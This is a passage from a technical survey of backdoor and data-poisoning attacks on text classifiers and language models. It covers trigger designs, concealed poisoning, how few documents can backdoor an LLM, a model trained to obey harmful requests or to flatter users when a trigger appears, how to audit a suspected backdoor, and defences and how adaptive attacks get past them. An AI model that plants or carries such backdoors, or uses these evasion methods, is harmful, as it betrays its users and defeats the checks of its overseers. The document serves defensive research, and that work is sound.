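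Later work still uses the template. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines it with the subjunctive mood. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) uses Hidden Killer as one of three test attacks, poisoning 10% of the examples outside the target class. But *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes syntax and style, which are harder to see, as less effective triggers than words.

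### Poison with correct labels, or without the trigger

Someone who inspects the training data can find the poison in all these attacks by its wrong labels, if not by its trigger. Gan and colleagues avoided wrong labels altogether. Their attacker picks one future input, say a negative review, that the model should call positive, and works as follows:

1. Find the positive training sentences whose BERT embeddings are closest to the chosen review's.
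2. Replace words in them with near-synonyms, using a genetic search, to bring the embeddings closer still. Limits on similarity and perplexity keep the sentences positive and fluent.
3. Add the results to the training set with their correct label, "positive".

The model learns to label text in this region of the embedding space as positive, and the chosen review lies inside it. About 40 such examples were enough on SST-2, where the attack succeeded in 98.0% of 300 attempts. The success rate was 99.0% on OLID and 92.8% on AG News. Annotators who checked examples from the poisoned training sets found at least 99% of the labels correct.

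Gan and colleagues call this attack a backdoor, but it has no trigger and affects one chosen input, so the attacker must know in advance the exact text they will submit. Gan and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed while training on the poisoned data, which probably helped the attack, because retraining BERT could have moved the poisoned examples away from the chosen review.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, kept the trigger but hid it from anyone searching the training data. They wanted a sentiment model to label any sentence about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive, without that phrase appearing in the poison. This is a problem with one optimisation inside another:

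choose the poison to minimise L_adv(θ*), where θ* are the weights that result from training on the clean data plus the poison

L_adv is the loss on negative sentences that contain the trigger phrase, with "positive" as the target label. Training a new model to test every candidate would take too long, so the attack simulates a single training step and uses gradients to estimate how changing each poison token would affect L_adv after that step. It starts with negative sentences about the film, labelled positive, and uses these estimates to replace tokens until none of the phrase is left. In one of the resulting sentences, "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice" is described as "a big fat waste of time".

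With 50 poisoned examples that omitted the trigger phrase in a training set of 67,439, a RoBERTa model misclassified 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. The rate was 100% when the 50 examples contained the phrase, so concealing it roughly halved the attack's success. Accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The poisoned examples still had wrong labels and odd English that could give them away, but a search for "James Bond" would have found none of them.

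The same method worked less well on models that produce text. With 150 concealed examples, a language model wrote negative text about the Apple iPhone in nearly 20% of samples. A German–English translation model turned "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, but Wallace and colleagues had to allow the word "coffee" in the poison. In all three cases, the attacker doesn't have to submit anything after training. Customers activate the backdoor themselves when they discuss the film or the phone.

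### How many documents does it take to poison a large model?

Large language models train on billions of tokens of web text, and researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of it, perhaps 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents of that length were enough to plant a backdoor.

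The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

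Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short made-up trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, they measured how much the output's perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt, and counted a rise above 50 as a success.

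With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. Doubling the clean data for the smaller models also made little difference, so the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

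Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, in which an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German after a trigger. However, the number of poisoned examples needed was not perfectly constant. It rose when many of them were in the same training batch, perhaps because the model has to update its weights a certain number of times to learn the rule.

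Fine-tuning gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time across the same range of clean data. The learning rate had a larger effect. In one test, changing it moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

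Planting these backdoors was much easier than making them survive further training. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the full training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier evidence on the question as inconclusive.

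In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. It also argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any chosen page into a company's training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

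## Telling a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial failure

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels a hostile film review "positive". The review may contain wording that the classifier was always likely to get wrong, or someone may have trained the classifier to respond to that wording. The wrong label looks the same either way, but the owner needs to know which happened. Extra training examples may fix an ordinary weakness, while a backdoor means that the owner can't trust the training data or whoever supplied the model.

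| | Evasion attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | after training | during training, and usually again at test time |
| What the attacker controls | the input | training examples, weights or the whole training process |
| The change to the text | usually the result of a separate search for each text | a word, phrase, syntax or style chosen in advance |
| Effect on a clean model | causes the error, since the weakness arose without tampering | should be none |
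| Cost in advance | little, unless the attacker trains a substitute | planting the poison and getting someone to use the model |
| Cost per text | queries or computation | applying the trigger once |

Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, gives "happyy" as an example of an adversarial typo and "wow!" as an example of a backdoor trigger. A backdoor trigger should affect only the poisoned model. Sun reports that triggers of this kind succeeded 100% of the time, but doesn't report how a clean model responded to them. That comparison matters because "wow!" could make any model rate a review as more positive.

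Some attacks don't fit the table. A universal adversarial trigger is fixed in advance but works on a clean model, while Gan and colleagues' poisoning attack affects only one chosen text. The only reliable difference is whether the attacker tampered with training, and the output doesn't show that.

### One rewriting, two attacks

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used the same tool, STRAP, for both adversarial and backdoor attacks. STRAP rewrites a sentence in another style. One model writes plain paraphrases of sentences from many styles, and a second learns to turn those paraphrases back into a particular style, so that it can apply that style to new sentences. The styles were Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics.

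In the evasion attack, the attacker rewrites a text in all five styles and submits the versions to a clean model, repeating this with new random seeds for up to 50 queries. The attack needs only the model's labels. In one example, the model still labeled a review calling a film "an eye-opener" as positive in four styles, but labeled it negative when it was rewritten as a tweet.

In the backdoor attack, the attacker picks one style in advance. Qi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original sentences from restyled ones and chose the style that BERT recognised most accurately. On SST-2 this was the Bible style, with 94.69% accuracy, while tweets had the lowest accuracy at 78.43%. They then rewrote some training sentences in the chosen style and gave them the target label. They also trained the model to identify the poisoned examples, which requires control over training. Without this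 task the success rate fell only from 94.70% to 92.16%, so an attacker who only supplied the data could do almost as well.

The table gives the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Evasion success | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary text, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.47% | 94.70% | 91.71% → 88.58% |
| Hate speech (HS) | 51.25% | 90.67% | 92.35% → 89.89% |
| News topics (AG) | 58.36% | 97.64% | 91.23% → 90.76% |

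People judged that only 49.5% of 200 adversarial examples for SST-2 kept the original sentiment, which brings the corrected evasion success rate down to about 45%. For the backdoor, Qi and colleagues asked people only whether the rewritten sentences looked machine-made, and nobody checked whether the sentences kept their original labels. The annotators were bad at spotting them, with an F1 score of 15.09, compared with 85.37 for rare-word triggers.

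The backdoor needs no queries and works more consistently across the datasets. But restyling also fools clean models, so some of the backdoor's successes would have happened without poisoning. Qi and colleagues did not report how often a clean model gave the target label to the same restyled texts.

### Subtracting the clean model's errors

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, supplied the missing comparison. They trained one model on clean data and another on a partly poisoned version, then ran both on the same triggered test set. Their measure is the attack success rate difference:

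ASRD = |success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on the clean model|

A "success" on the clean model means that the model gives the attacker's label even though it has no backdoor. The last column of the table divides the difference by its largest possible value, 100 minus the clean rate, and is not part of their measure.

| Trigger | Dataset | Model | Poisoned | Clean | Difference | Share of possible difference |
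|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | SST-2 | BERT | 100 | 8.92 | 91.08 | 100% |
| Syntax | SST-2 | BERT | 98.18 | 25.46 | 72.72 | 98% |
| Syntax | SST-2 | LSTM | 93.08 | 47.59 | 45.49 | 87% |
| Bible style | SST-2 | BERT | 94.70 | 79.98 | 14.72 | 74% |
| Syntax | AG | BERT | 94.09 | 6.02 | 88.07 | 94% |
| Syntax | AG | LSTM | 98.49 | 4.82 | 93.67 | 98% |
| Bible style | HS | BERT | 90.67 | 89.55 | 1.12 | 11% |

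The rare token barely affects the clean model, whose 8.92% is close to BERT's ordinary error rate on these reviews. Hidden Killer's syntactic trigger misleads clean BERT on a quarter of the reviews and the clean LSTM on almost half. The clean rate is low on news topics because reordering the clauses rarely changes a story's topic and, with four topics, a mistaken model will often pick a wrong label that isn't the attacker's.

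Shen and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not the main reason for the high success rates of style and syntax attacks. Their figures support this for style but not for syntax, where the poisoning accounts for nearly half of the success rate on the LSTM and most of it in the other cases.

### Why clean models fail on triggered text

Shen and colleagues give two causes, one of which is that the rewritten text is unfamiliar. A perplexity test classed 21.1% of the Poetry-style SST-2 sentences as unlike the training data. But the clean BERT model gave the target label to 79.45% of the Poetry-style sentences, so unfamiliar text can explain at most about a quarter of those cases. The differences between styles also count against this explanation. BERT distinguished the Bible style from ordinary reviews most easily, yet that style misled the clean model less often (79.98%) than Shakespeare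 (85.03%) or lyrics (85.34%).

The other cause is that rewriting can change the correct label. If a negative review becomes "this is the great work of polanski", the model is right to call it positive. Shen and colleagues give four such examples but don't estimate how common they are. The human check by Qi and colleagues suggests that they are very common, although it covered only texts that had fooled a model. Changed labels may therefore explain more of the clean rate than unfamiliar text does, but confirming this would require labeling a random sample of the restyled sentences.

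Some of the style figures also need an independent check. Shen and colleagues report that, on AG News, a clean BERT gave the target label to 83.27% of Bible-style stories from the other three topics. If the topics are equally common, rewriting each story once in Bible style should fool the model on roughly 60% of all stories. The evasion attack by Qi and colleagues could try five styles, including Bible, and up to 50 versions, but succeeded on only 58.36%. The clean rates for the Bible and Poetry styles on AG News also differ by exactly 1.00, 1.00 and 2.00 points for the three models tested, which looks more like a copying error than a result.

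### What the difference leaves out

If we subtract the clean model's errors from the poisoned model's, we attribute to the backdoor only the errors that poisoning added. Suppose a clean model mislabels 80 of 100 triggered reviews and a poisoned model mislabels 95. The difference is 15, but the poisoned model may have learned a rule that would produce all 95 errors by itself. We can't tell whether it learned such a rule from the 80 reviews that the clean model mislabels.

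The 20 reviews that the clean model gets right are more informative, and the last column of the table estimates what share of such texts the backdoor works on. This estimate assumes that the poisoned model repeats all the clean model's errors, which a tester can check by comparing the two models text by text. On SST-2, the Bible-style backdoor works on about three-quarters of the texts that the clean model gets right. In the hate-speech data it works on about a tenth, and a difference of 1.12 points could easily be due to chance.

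Comparisons between models can also mislead when the trigger often succeeds on clean models. For the syntactic trigger, the difference in success rate between the poisoned and clean models is 27 points smaller for the LSTM than for BERT, mostly because the clean LSTM handles rewritten text less well. The attacker still succeeds against the poisoned LSTM 93% of the time, so the smaller difference doesn't make it safer. Shen and colleagues accept that an attack combining evasion with a backdoor may be stronger than either alone. The total success rate, corrected for validity, measures the danger to a user, and the difference measures how much of that danger came from poisoning. An attacker might reasonably decide that 15 more points on SST-2 aren't worth the trouble of poisoning.

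The absolute value in the formula is a small flaw. If poisoning made a model more resistant to the trigger, the measured attack strength would still be positive, so testers should keep the sign.

### Later use of the same control

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the same control but described the clean model's rate as a "rough lower bound" on an attack's success rate after a defence. The table compares their clean rates for BERT with those of Shen and colleagues.

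| Trigger | Dataset | Shen and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | SST-2 | 8.92% | 9.0% |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.46% | 16.9% |
| Syntax | AG | 6.02% | 4.1% |
| Rare tokens | OLID (offensive language) | 8.24% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | OLID (offensive language) | 3.76% | 59.0% |

The SST-2 and AG figures are fairly close, although He and colleagues used a larger version of SST-2 and chose "negative" as the target label. But on OLID, subtracting the clean rate leaves 95 points for the syntactic trigger in one paper and 41 in the other. A tester therefore has to measure the clean rate with the same data, target label and rewriting tool as the attack, rather than take it from a published paper.

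The OLID results from He and colleagues also show why testers need a second control. Their clean model classified about a third of offensive texts as inoffensive when the only change was a few rare words, so much of the 59.0% is probably ordinary error. Also running the clean model on unaltered texts would separate those errors from the ones that rewriting causes. He and colleagues suspect that the syntactic attack corrupts some inputs with bad paraphrases, which is consistent with Shen and colleagues' point about changed labels.

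### Investigating a strange failure

An auditor usually starts with one odd output and no test set of inputs containing the trigger. Suppose a comment filter approves an abusive comment that contains the phrase "under a copper moon". After people confirm that the comment is abusive, the auditor can proceed as follows.

1. **Try clean reference models.** The auditor trains several models of the same type on trusted data and gives them the comment. If they approve it too, the failure needs no backdoor to explain it. If they reject it, the auditor has learned little so far, because evasion texts often fool only the model they were made for.
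2. **Vary the carrier text.** The auditor adds the phrase to 300 unrelated abusive comments. Suppose the suspect filter approves 282 of them (94%), compared with 24 (8%) without the phrase, while the reference models approve an average of 27 (9%) with it. The phrase then works on almost any comment, but only in the suspect filter.
3. **Vary the trigger.** The auditor tries "under a silver moon", the separate words, and other phrases of the same length. If none of these has much effect, the filter is responding to the exact phrase. For a suspected syntactic trigger, the auditor should keep the syntax and change the wording, then do the reverse, because Hidden Killer's models seemed to respond partly to the paraphraser's typical wording.
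4. **Inspect the training data.** The auditor looks for the phrase, checks the labels of the examples that contain it, and finds out who supplied them.

For the last step, He and colleagues use a score that measures how strongly a feature goes with a label:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of training texts with the feature, p̂ is the share of those texts with the label, and p is the label's share of the whole dataset. If 140 comments contain the phrase, 138 of them have the label "acceptable", and half of all comments have that label, z is about 11.5. An association this strong is very unlikely to be chance, but it can arise without tampering, like the one between negative words and "contradiction" in SNLI. Wrong labels are better evidence of tampering. If people find that 120 of the 138 comments are plainly abusive, someone has probably poisoned the data, or a labelling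 process has gone badly wrong.

The score can also help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. He et al. flagged words with extreme scores and removed the training examples that contained them. Against the syntactic trigger on SST-2, this missed only 1.2% of the poisoned examples but discarded 26.5% of the clean ones. On AG News, it missed 25.9% of the poisoned examples, and scoring paths through the parse tree instead of words reduced that to 8.0%. For style triggers, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a distinctive style such as the Bible's may make a more effective backdoor but is easier to spot as an outlier.

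An auditor who has the training data but no trusted alternative can remove the suspicious examples, retrain and repeat the test. If the phrase stops working, those examples caused the failure. If it still works, the auditor can't rule out a backdoor, because a little remaining poison may be enough. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time after about 93% of the syntactic poison was removed from AG News. Searching for the phrase would also miss concealed poison like that of Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, which never contains the trigger.

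The table shows the likeliest explanations for each combination of results.

| | Change works on many texts | Change works on one text |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean models fail too** | a shared weakness, such as a universal trigger or an unfamiliar style | an adversarial example that transfers |
| **Clean models resist** | a backdoor, or a universal trigger fitted to the suspect model | an adversarial example fitted to the suspect model, or poisoning aimed at one text |

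Inspecting the training data may settle the cases in the bottom row, but a failure in the top row doesn't prove that the model is free of poison. On SST-2, clean models also fail on most Bible-style texts, so an auditor who tried only a few would mistake the Bible-style backdoor for a shared weakness.

### What an auditor can't decide without a clean model

Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor can show that a phrase controls the output, but can't tell from the model's behaviour whether poisoning is the cause. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the general argument with images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an image classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with its training data. They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. A hat on another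 animal then pushed the model towards "cat". They conclude that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making some assumption about the data or the attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes as more training examples contain it. The change from training on none of these examples to training on all of them is close to what Shen and colleagues measure, but estimating this change takes many training runs. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image models in one demonstration.

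Tools that scan a finished model for triggers have the same difficulty with natural features. *EX-RAY* (2021) found that one scanner could wrongly flag more than 400 of 552 clean image models when it searched for triggers as large as 3,200 pixels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US intelligence agencies' research programme, says that such "natural Trojans" make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the researchers had reference models for comparison. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because so many text triggers are possible.

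A clean reference model is also hardest to get for a large language model, since few auditors can afford to train one. They can compare the model with an earlier version or another company's model, but a difference in behavior might come from the design or the ordinary training data. According to *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, poisoned data made Google's translation system render "AIDS patients" as "Wuhan residents" in 2021. An outsider who saw only that output could not have ruled out other causes.

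Even a clean model may not help if nobody has seen a failure yet. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess the phrase, because the model's ordinary answers don't reveal it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every efficient test, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the model treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest, and a valid signature lets the attacker choose the output. Someone without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if they can query both. A second construction hides the backdoor from someone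 who can read all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer.

The signature differs for every input, so copying it from one input to another does nothing. An auditor who found one of these inputs would see that the change worked only on that input and would probably take it for an ordinary adversarial example. Running the input through the original model would reveal the difference, but a dishonest trainer's customer may never have had that model.

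## Testing a defence against text attacks

Every defence works against a particular set of changes to a text, so a claim of robustness means little until the tester knows that set. A model trained to resist near-synonyms may still fail on a paraphrase. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort most defences into adversarial training, methods that find or correct altered text (such as spell-checking), and certification. The table adds backdoor screening.

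| Defence | What it promises | Limit of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | fewer errors under attack | mainly attacks like those used in training |
| Certification | no allowed change can alter the label | only changes in the stated set |
| Detection | a warning about some altered texts | attacks that leave the sign the detector looks for |
| Backdoor screening | fewer working triggers | triggers of the kind the screen can recognise |

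### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to minimise

Σ max J(x′, y), with the maximum taken over all x′ in S(x)

which is the loss on the worst allowed version of each training text. Finding that version would mean running a full attack at every training step, so developers usually train on random versions or use a fast, weaker attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a fast attack, and a stronger search still fooled their model.

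Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested training on random word substitutions as a defence. Their attacker could replace every word in an IMDB film review with any of up to eight near neighbours, which gave the median review 10³¹ versions. A convolutional network trained on four random versions of each review classified 35.2% of reviews correctly under a genetic attack, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training. The random versions included few of the most damaging combinations of substitutions.

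Stronger methods do much better against word replacement. ASCC, for example, trains on whole regions of the embedding space around each word's synonyms. In *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a network trained this way kept 74.0% to 75.5% accuracy on IMDB under three attacks, while an ordinary network fell below 3%. But all three attacks replace words with near-synonyms, so these results don't show how the network would handle a paraphrase. Training on one form of an attack may not even protect against another form of the same attack, as Jia and Liang found when they moved their distracting sentence and changed its fake answers. A tester should therefore include at least one attack from a family that the developers didn't use in training.

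### Proving that no substitution works

A model is certified on a text x if someone has proved that f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x). Testing every version is rarely possible. If each of 20 words has five substitutes, there are six choices per word and 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 116 years to test at a million a second. A certification method therefore has to calculate bounds that hold for the whole set, or draw a sample and use statistics.

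Jia and colleagues found that giving each word the same embedding as its neighbours, so that swapping them has no effect, would merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group through chains of neighbours. That group included both "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bounds instead. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, a and b. A word has the embedding (1, 0), and its two substitutes have (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.1). The smallest box around all three runs from 0.6 to 1 in a and from −0.1 to 0.3 in b. If the next layer computes 2a − b, its output for any point in the box lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The three words give 2, 1.3 and 1.3, so the lower limit is lower than necessary. It comes from the corner (0.6, 0.3), which isn't the embedding of any of them.

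The method draws such a box for every word and carries the limits through each layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. Jia and colleagues also used the limits in training, by minimising

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the worst loss

where κ sets the balance between the two. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

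| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random altered versions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy on the worst allowed versions lies between the two columns, because an attack can miss errors and the limits can be too loose. For the network trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by less than one percentage point. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and the proof doesn't cover inserted or deleted words. The method also works poorly on deep models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow so quickly from layer to layer that they are useless for BERT.

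### Certifying by random sampling

Randomised smoothing can certify larger models because it needs only their outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces the words of a text many times, classifies each version and takes the most common label. An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes the vote only slightly, because the two words share most of their random replacements.

Let g(c) be the share of random versions that get label c. If the attacker may change every word, no allowed substitution can change any g(c) by more than

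q = 1 − (o₁ · o₂ · … · o_L)

where oᵢ is the smallest overlap between word i's list of random replacements and the list of any of its synonyms. The text is certified if

g(correct label) − g(runner-up) − 2q > 0

Suppose a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, so that q is about 0.23. A vote of 90% to 10% gives 0.80 − 0.46 = 0.34, which is positive, so the text is certified. A vote of 70% to 30% gives 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06, so the text is not certified, although it may still be safe. The vote shares are estimated from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

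Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT. With smaller models, certified accuracy was 81.16% on IMDB but only 24.92% on Amazon reviews. Adding randomness by increasing the list of random replacements from 20 to 100 words raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 65.58% to 81.16%. With 1,000 words it fell to 65.13%, because the network then classified only 67.54% of unaltered reviews correctly.

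*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to reordered, inserted and deleted words. For BERT on IMDB, the best certified accuracies were 89.6% for substitution, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, while an ordinary BERT scored 91.52% on unaltered reviews. The certified figures look surprisingly high partly because a text counts even if its certificate covers only very small changes. Certified accuracy falls when certificates must cover larger changes. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 random versions of each of 500 texts, or 50 million in all, to reach 99.9% confidence in each certificate.

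Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues report 74.2% for their method on IMDB, but Ye and colleagues, who used different synonym lists, report 79.74% for the same method.

The word "certified" also needs checking. Bouri and colleagues' S-GBT limits both the slope of a model's output and its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. If δⱼ is the change in input number j, the output changes by at most

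Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where M limits the slope and T the curvature. However, M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself and the second only makes it looser. Penalising curvature may still help in training, but it doesn't tighten this guarantee.

The paper's headline result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo questions, but this is the accuracy under one attack, particle swarm, on 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly. The network's ordinary accuracy was only 63.3%, so it would withstand the attack on about 57% of all texts. GBM, an earlier method that limits only the slope, scored 67.3%. Bouri and colleagues say they measured every method on correctly classified texts, but their IMDB figures for interval bounds (81.7% ordinary accuracy and 76.0% under the genetic attack) closely match those of Jia and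 colleagues, who counted all texts. If the GBM figure also counts all texts, S-GBT did worse. The experiments covered only LSTMs and convolutional networks, with up to eight neighbours per word and no deletions.

None of these certificates covers free paraphrase, because there is no complete list of acceptable paraphrases for a proof to cover. Even within the stated set, a certificate shows only that the model's label stays the same, which helps only if the correct label does too. Chiang and Lee found that embedding neighbours are often not synonyms, so a certified model may be guaranteed to ignore a substitution that should change its answer.

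### Detecting altered text

A detector examines each text before the classifier's answer takes effect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model whose training included spotting words that another model had replaced. Word-replacement attacks leave similar traces. The detector works in three steps:

1. ELECTRA gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
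2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It compares the classifier's confidence in its original answer before and after masking, and raises an alarm if the squared difference exceeds 0.09, a change of about 0.3.

In one example, an attack changes "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a technology story. The classifier then labels the story world news with a confidence of 0.54. Masking restores the technology label with a confidence of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The squared difference between the two world news scores is therefore at least 0.25, and the detector raises an alarm.

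Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on BERT classifiers for news, film reviews and business reviews, using the attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an altered text as more suspicious than an ordinary one, was between 96.5% and 98.9%. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, it caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a busy website. If 100 of 10,000 comments are adversarial, a detector that catches 98 of them will also flag 990 ordinary comments, and only 9% of its alarms will be correct. But the detector runs quickly because it needs only two queries to the classifier. It processed 2,444 texts in 35.3 seconds, compared with 384.1 seconds for another detector that deletes each word in turn.

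All four attacks replace words, and none was designed to avoid the detector. A fluent paraphrase may contain no word that looks out of place, so these results give little reason to expect the detector to catch paraphrases. The detector also needs a suitable ELECTRA model for each language.

### Screening for backdoors

According to *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), ONION, the word-deleting filter tried against Hidden Killer, gives word i the score

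fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. If the trigger "cf" raises a sentence's perplexity from 90 to 400, its score is 310, and ONION deletes it.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP as a defence that adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence in ordinary texts. A backdoor trigger tends to keep the confidence high, so a text is suspicious if adding the word hardly changes the model's confidence.

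Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, compared these methods with their own, which acts during training. They had found that a model's first layers hold enough information to recognise a trigger but too little to do the main task well. They therefore attach a small extra classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer. Its loss gives extra weight to easy examples, so it quickly learns the poisoned ones. For each example, the method then computes

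W = honeypot's loss on the example / main classifier's recent average loss

and the main classifier ignores the example if W is below 0.1. If the average loss is 0.6, a poisoned example with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a W of 0.03 and drops out, while a clean one with a loss of 0.5 has a W of 0.83 and stays. The developer removes the honeypot after training.

The table gives attack success rates for RoBERTa on film-review sentences. Tang and colleagues applied ONION and RAP to the training data to make the comparison fair.

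| Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Bible style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ONION | 21.86% | 91.35% | 98.50% | 100% |
| RAP | 82.23% | 92.21% | 77.93% | 78.75% |
| Honeypot | 6.56% | 7.71% | 20.87% | 22.90% |

ONION again fails against syntactic attacks, because deleting words one at a time can't undo a reordering of clauses. It even misses a fixed trigger sentence, since each word in the sentence fits the words around it.

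The honeypot's results are much better, and accuracy on clean text fell by only one or two points. But the rate of 20.87% for Bible style is surprisingly low. Shen and colleagues found that a clean BERT gave the attacker's label to 79.98% of Bible-style sentences from the same dataset, so removing a backdoor shouldn't by itself lower the rate that far. A different target label or a different method of rewriting the sentences might explain the gap.

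Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack success rate for rare words from 6.52% to 34.57%, while raising it to 0.4 cut ordinary accuracy to 83.54%. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison will struggle to choose the right value. Because the honeypot catches poisoned examples during fine-tuning, it offers no obvious protection against a backdoor already present in downloaded weights.

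### When the attacker knows the defence

All the detection results above come from static tests, in which the attack stays the same after the defender adds the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows how much the results of the two tests can differ, using attacks that infer a tokenizer's training data. One defence reduced an attack's AUC to 0.548, where 0.5 is random guessing, but an adapted attack raised it back to 0.694.

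*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It argues that testing against fixed attacks makes defences look stronger than they are, and recommends including human attackers in the tests as well.

Some papers include an adaptive test of their own defence. Tang and colleagues tried three known ways of making poison harder for the honeypot to learn, then combined them, and the attack success rate stayed below 25%. That is encouraging, but they used a fixed-sentence trigger, which the honeypot handles well, and not the style or syntax triggers, which it handles less well. Developers also have little reason to spend months breaking their own defence, so an adaptive test by someone else is more convincing.

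If a tester tries several adaptive attacks, the result should reflect the worst case. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main result. A stricter rule counts a text as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that succeed on 20% and 15% of texts may together break as many as 35%.

### A test plan for a moderation classifier

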